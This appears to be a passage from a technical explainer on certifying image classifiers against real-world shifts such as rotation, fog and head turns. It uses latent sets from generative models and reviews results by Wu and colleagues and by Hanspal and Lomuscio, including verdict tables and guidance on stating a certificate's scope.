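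The "farthest image" column doesn't measure excess either. If x̃ is a foggy photograph, a correctly pixelated version of the same photograph is far from x̃ and still belongs in the set. Whether an image counts as excess can also depend on what the author intended. The learned ball contains images that are partly foggy and partly pixelated. These are excess if the specification covers 12 separate corruptions, but not if it covers poor image quality in general.

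A verifier can rule out excess for any property that a small network or program can check, as with ApproxLine and an attribute network. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) does this for plans instead of images. For a box in latent space, it bounds the output of the generator followed by a yes-or-no check. If both bounds equal 1, every plan decoded from the box passes, and the method tries a larger box. A specification's author could enlarge a set of images in the same way, using average brightness or an estimated angle as the check. In the conditional-GAN benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the second network gives a real-or-fake score as well as a distance, and a specification could require that score to stay high. A high score would be weaker evidence, because the two networks were trained together.

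### Certifying classifiers against learned shifts

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) used these learned sets for deterministic proofs in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*. They trained one conditional VAE for each kind of change, attached it to a classifier, and used a verifier to try to prove that the classifier is correct for every latent vector within a radius δ.

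The generator's last layer was difficult to verify because it applies a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, to every pixel value, of which there are 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The verifiers that Wu and colleagues wanted to use handle functions made of straight pieces. Their method adds detail only where it is needed for a proof.

1. Replace each sigmoid with the region between two straight lines that enclose it over its possible range of inputs.
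2. Try to prove the property for this looser network. A proof also holds for the original, because the region contains the true curve.
3. If the verifier returns a counterexample, compare its values with the true sigmoids. If they all match, the counterexample is genuine.
4. Otherwise, add bounds that exclude the false values and try again.

For example, the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. If a counterexample gives one sigmoid an input of 0 and an output of 0.7, no image could produce it. The method then adds an upper bound made of two straight pieces that meet at (0, 0.5). Wu and colleagues prove that two pieces can always exclude a false point. The method adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round.

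Across ten combinations of generator and classifier, the refinement raised the average provable radius by roughly 5% to 13% over the same verifier without it. For one MNIST combination, the radius rose from 0.139 to 0.157, and the average solving time rose from 8 seconds to 84.

They then tried to certify 100 correctly classified test images for each kind of change, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. The table shows six of the ten changes.

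| Images | Change | Certified at δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST | rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could use such counts to find the changes a network is most vulnerable to. Comparisons between rows are unreliable, though, because the generator scales δ by its own spread, as they note elsewhere, so the same δ can mean different amounts of change in different models. A δ of 0.1 might rotate a digit a long way in one model but barely brighten it in another. The images without a certificate also include any for which the verifier ran out of time.

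These radii probably cover a small part of each change. If a generator had a single latent number that followed its prior, 8% of the changes would lie within 0.1 and 38% within 0.5. The shares would be smaller with more latent numbers. An author could measure coverage directly with held-out pairs. For rotation, this would mean turning test digits by known angles, encoding them, and reporting which angles fall inside the ball at each δ.

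Wu and colleagues also compared training methods on sheared digits. Two methods trained without information about shear had nearly the same accuracy on generated sheared digits, 78.7% and 79.5%, yet the verifier certified 37.0% of images for one and 73.8% for the other at δ = 0.1. A third method, which adds images generated by a learned model of shear to the training data, reached 96.5% accuracy and 86.6% certified. They conclude that accuracy is not necessarily a good guide to robustness. Some of the gap between 37.0% and 73.8% may instead reflect how easy each network is to verify.

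Neither Wong and Kolter nor Wu and colleagues claim that the learned sets match reality. Wong and Kolter's theorems require favourable conditions that "may not hold in practice". Wu and colleagues say that in future work people will need to check both the shifts a generator has captured and the counterexamples a verifier returns. They compare this to industrial verification, where engineers keep revising a specification together with the team that builds the product.

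### When the decoder cannot draw the attribute

A variation missing from the generative model can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Suppose an author wants to prove that glasses don't affect a gender classifier, and encodes one photograph of a person without glasses and one with them. If the decoder has never learned to draw glasses, every point between the two codes decodes to nearly the same bare face. The classifier's answer stays the same, so the verifier returns a proof, but that proof covers no images with glasses.

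Hanspal and Lomuscio describe two ways this can happen. The encoder may map faces with and without glasses to the same latent vector, or the decoder may not be expressive enough to draw the difference. An author can easily detect either fault by decoding both ends of the segment and checking whether the attribute has changed.

Their own solution removes the decoder from the proof. They split the classifier into its early layers, which turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and its last layers, which turn the features into an answer. After the early layers they attach an encoding head, an invertible map from the features h to a latent vector z of the same length, so each z corresponds to exactly one h. They train the head together with a decoder as a VAE and keep the classifier's weights frozen if they can.

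The author then states a latent set, and the verifier maps it back to features through the inverse of the head and checks the classifier's last layers on all of them. As in AuditAI, the proof skips the decoder, which is used only for training and for drawing counterexamples. It also skips the classifier's early layers, which shortens the computation. The set contains the exact features of the original photographs instead of a decoder's reconstructions. The classifier gives the same output for any two images with identical features, so an attribute that the early layers ignore does not cause a false proof.

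One might object that the network under test helps to define its own test. Hanspal and Lomuscio fairly reply that the early layers and the head together act as an encoder like any other, but their approach can still miss failures. Suppose the early layers give a face at 25 degrees features typical of the wrong gender. The features on the path from 0 to 30 degrees may all be classified correctly, so the verifier certifies the path although the classifier fails on the real face at 25 degrees. A decoder that drew this face correctly would have let the verifier find the failure.

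For a segment, the head's training may not matter. If the head is a single linear layer, its inverse maps a straight latent segment to the straight line between the two photographs' features, whatever weights the head has learned. Hanspal and Lomuscio report that one layer was enough. They also found that training the VAE in other ways did not notably change the verdicts, which fits this calculation. If their heads had no activation function, their proofs about segments were proofs about blends of two feature vectors.

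### One classifier, seven sets of verdicts

Hanspal and Lomuscio compared the two approaches on a small gender classifier with 92% accuracy on 64 × 64 CelebA faces. In each of 100 queries, they checked whether the classifier's answer stays the same along the latent segment between a face and its mirror image. The table shows results for three decoders and for heads attached at four depths of the classifier, where a larger head means an earlier split.

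| What defines the set | Activations in the proof | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Seconds per proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tiny decoder | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 |
| deeper decoder | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-18 decoder | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | none proved |
| head with 32 features | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| head with 64 features | 192 | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| head with 192 features | 576 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 1.1 |
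| head with 392 features | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |

A better verifier could add proofs only for queries in the undecided column, because no verifier can turn a genuine counterexample into a proof. No query was undecided for the tiny decoder, so all 38 extra proofs in its rise from 61 to 99 come from the changed specification. For the deeper decoder, a perfect verifier would have proved at most 64 + 7 = 71 queries, so at least 17 of the extra proofs come from the specification. For the ResNet-18 decoder, the limit is 58, and at least 30 do.

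The new specification does have a practical advantage, since it resolves every query in seconds, while unresolved queries with the ResNet-18 decoder took 802 seconds on average. The pattern also held for a larger classifier on 128 × 128 faces, where the three decoders gave 59, 66 and 0 proofs and the heads gave 95 or 96.

It is harder to say whether the heads' verdicts are closer to the truth about face rotation. The decoders' counterexamples may be excess because they show badly drawn faces, or the feature paths may miss some real poses on which the classifier fails. Image quality alone doesn't seem to explain the counterexamples. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured realism with the FID score, where lower is better. It improved from 219 for the tiny decoder to 107 and then 90, but the number of refuted queries went from 39 to 29 and then to at least 42. The number of proofs also varies between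 88 and 99 for the same classifier and kind of query, depending only on where the head is attached.

Other kinds of latent set gave mixed results. Hanspal and Lomuscio verified many inputs over almost the whole range of axes they had trained with labels, such as shear or rotation. When every latent coordinate could vary, the largest range they could verify was 0.01 in either direction, and fewer than 10% of queries passed at that range.

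### Do real poses lie on the path?

Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that the latent set captures the intended change, and they propose two measurements to check it. For a segment, they encode pictures taken at intermediate poses and measure how far each code lies from the path between the two ends. They divide this distance by √m, where m is the number of latent coordinates, to make spaces of different sizes comparable. If the path runs from (0, 0) to (10, 0) and the picture at 15 degrees has the code (5, 3), the distance is 3 and the result is 3/√2 ≈ 2.1.

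This is a direct test for omissions, because the intermediate pictures don't come from the generator. The distances were low for most queries compared with those in an untrained latent space. They fell further with a training loss that pushed the encoder and decoder towards being inverses, and when a network trained to tell real images from fake ones guided the path. Hanspal and Lomuscio report these distances for traffic signs, clothing and rendered objects, where a program could produce the intermediate poses. They report none for CelebA, so the head-flip results include no check that the paths contain a real turn.

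They could also use the measurement to check whether the poses come in the right order, by finding the point on the path nearest to each code. If the picture at 20 degrees falls nearer the start than the picture at 10 degrees, the path has a reversal. The largest distance among held-out poses could serve as a margin, the way Wong and Kolter set their radius. The author would widen the path until it contains every held-out pose. This would probably make many of the proofs fail, since a range of 0.01 in every coordinate was already too much for most queries.

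The measurement for an axis is the ratio of the largest wrong coordinate to the correct one. If a picture shows a digit sheared to the left, and the labelled coordinates are 0.9 for left shear, 0.27 for right shear and 0.1 for rotation, the ratio is 0.27/0.9 = 0.3. For a continuous change such as viewing angle, Hanspal and Lomuscio vary only the angle over a batch of pictures and divide the largest variance among the wrong coordinates by the variance of the correct one. The ratios were mostly low with labelled training and closer to 1 with ordinary training.

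A low ratio is good evidence that the labelled coordinates don't interfere with one another. It doesn't measure changes in attributes that lack their own coordinate, such as a person's identity, so the author still needs the attribute-change table for the decoded images.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have repeated these measurements with larger classifiers or newer generators. For proofs that go through a decoder, the distance to real images in the taxiing study is still the closest equivalent.

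### Counterexamples that disappear after decoding

With the invertible head, a counterexample is a latent vector whose features make the classifier's last layers give the wrong answer. Nobody can inspect a feature vector by eye, so Hanspal and Lomuscio decode the latent vector into an image and run the complete classifier on it. They count the counterexample as valid if the classifier also gets the image wrong. The table gives the share of counterexamples from 100 segment queries that are valid, before and after a further search.

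| Images | Valid after decoding | Valid after a local search | Search steps from the counterexample | Search steps without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA faces | 0.34 | 1 | 2.75 | 174 |
| traffic signs | 0.85 | 0.92 | 11 | 385 |
| clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.70 | 0.96 | 9.6 | 150 |

On CelebA, about two thirds of the counterexamples disappeared after decoding. The decoder is not an exact inverse of the encoder, so the decoded image has slightly different features, and the classifier may label it correctly. The original feature vector may also not correspond to any image. The fraction that remained, 0.34, is probably based on few cases, because the CelebA pipelines returned only 1 to 12 counterexamples per 100 queries.

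The local search starts at the latent counterexample and follows the classifier's gradient to a nearby point whose decoded image fools the complete classifier. On faces, it always succeeded, typically within three steps. An ordinary gradient search that didn't start from the verifier's counterexample needed 174 steps, so the counterexample was useful even when it was spurious.

An author who wants to report such a failure has two more things to check. The first is whether the search stayed within the stated latent set, since a point outside it doesn't refute the specification. The second is whether the decoded image shows the intended change and keeps its label. A person has to judge this, because a point in the set counts as a valid counterexample if the tested model gives the wrong answer on its decoded image.

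### What each verdict permits

The table lists what an author may claim after each verdict and what to check next. For a proof with an invertible head, "decoded image" in the first row becomes "feature vector".

| Verdict | What the author may say | What to check next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proved | The classifier gives an acceptable answer on every decoded image from this latent set. | Does the attribute change across the set? How close are held-out real images to the set, and does the classifier get those real images right? |
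| Refuted | The classifier fails on this decoded image. | Does the failure persist when the classifier runs normally on the image? Do people see the intended change and the original label? |
| Undecided | The verifier reached no answer within its limits. | Can a gradient search find a failure? Do smaller pieces of the set, or a longer time limit, give an answer? |

After a proof, the most valuable check is to run the classifier on real photographs of the certified subjects that show the intended change. A single mistake on a photograph from the intended set shows that the certificate doesn't extend to that set, however close the decoded images look. If the classifier makes no mistakes on photographs of 300 different subjects chosen at random, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate, at 95% confidence. The author can then report this limit beside the proof as a separate,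 weaker claim.

After a refutation, people should inspect the counterexample image. If it shows the intended change and still fits its label, the author has found a probable weakness and can look for a similar real photograph to confirm it. If it doesn't, the counterexample is an excess, and the author should narrow the latent set or retrain the generator before running the verifier again. Either way, the refutation doesn't show whether the classifier is safe on the rest of the set. After a failure at 28 degrees, for example, the author can split the segment to find out whether the classifier is safe from 0 to 27.

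Undecided queries are neither passes nor failures, so the results should be reported as ranges. The classifier is robust on between 64% and 71% of the queries with the deeper decoder, and on between 0% and 58% with the ResNet-18 decoder. The seven sets of verdicts show that replacing a generator that leaves many queries undecided with a smaller one changes the property being verified as well as the verification time. The coverage checks therefore have to be repeated for the new generator.

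A statement of scope should name the classifier, the generator and the latent set, and give the number of proofs and the evidence about real images. Here is an example with invented numbers: "For 240 of 300 test photographs, we proved that classifier f outputs 'no glasses' on every 64 × 64 image that generator G decodes from a latent segment calibrated to head turns of 0 to 30 degrees. We also tested real photographs of the same 300 people at 10, 20 and 30 degrees. The closest decoded image had a mean squared pixel error below 0.01 in 285 cases, and f was correct for 297. We did not test other lighting."

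Published results can be stated in the same form. For the head with 192 features, the statement would be: "For 88 of 100 queries on CelebA faces, the last three activation layers of the classifier provably give the same answer on every feature vector that the inverse head produces from the latent segment between a face and its mirror image. The study did not use photographs at intermediate angles to test whether that segment contains the real turn of the face."
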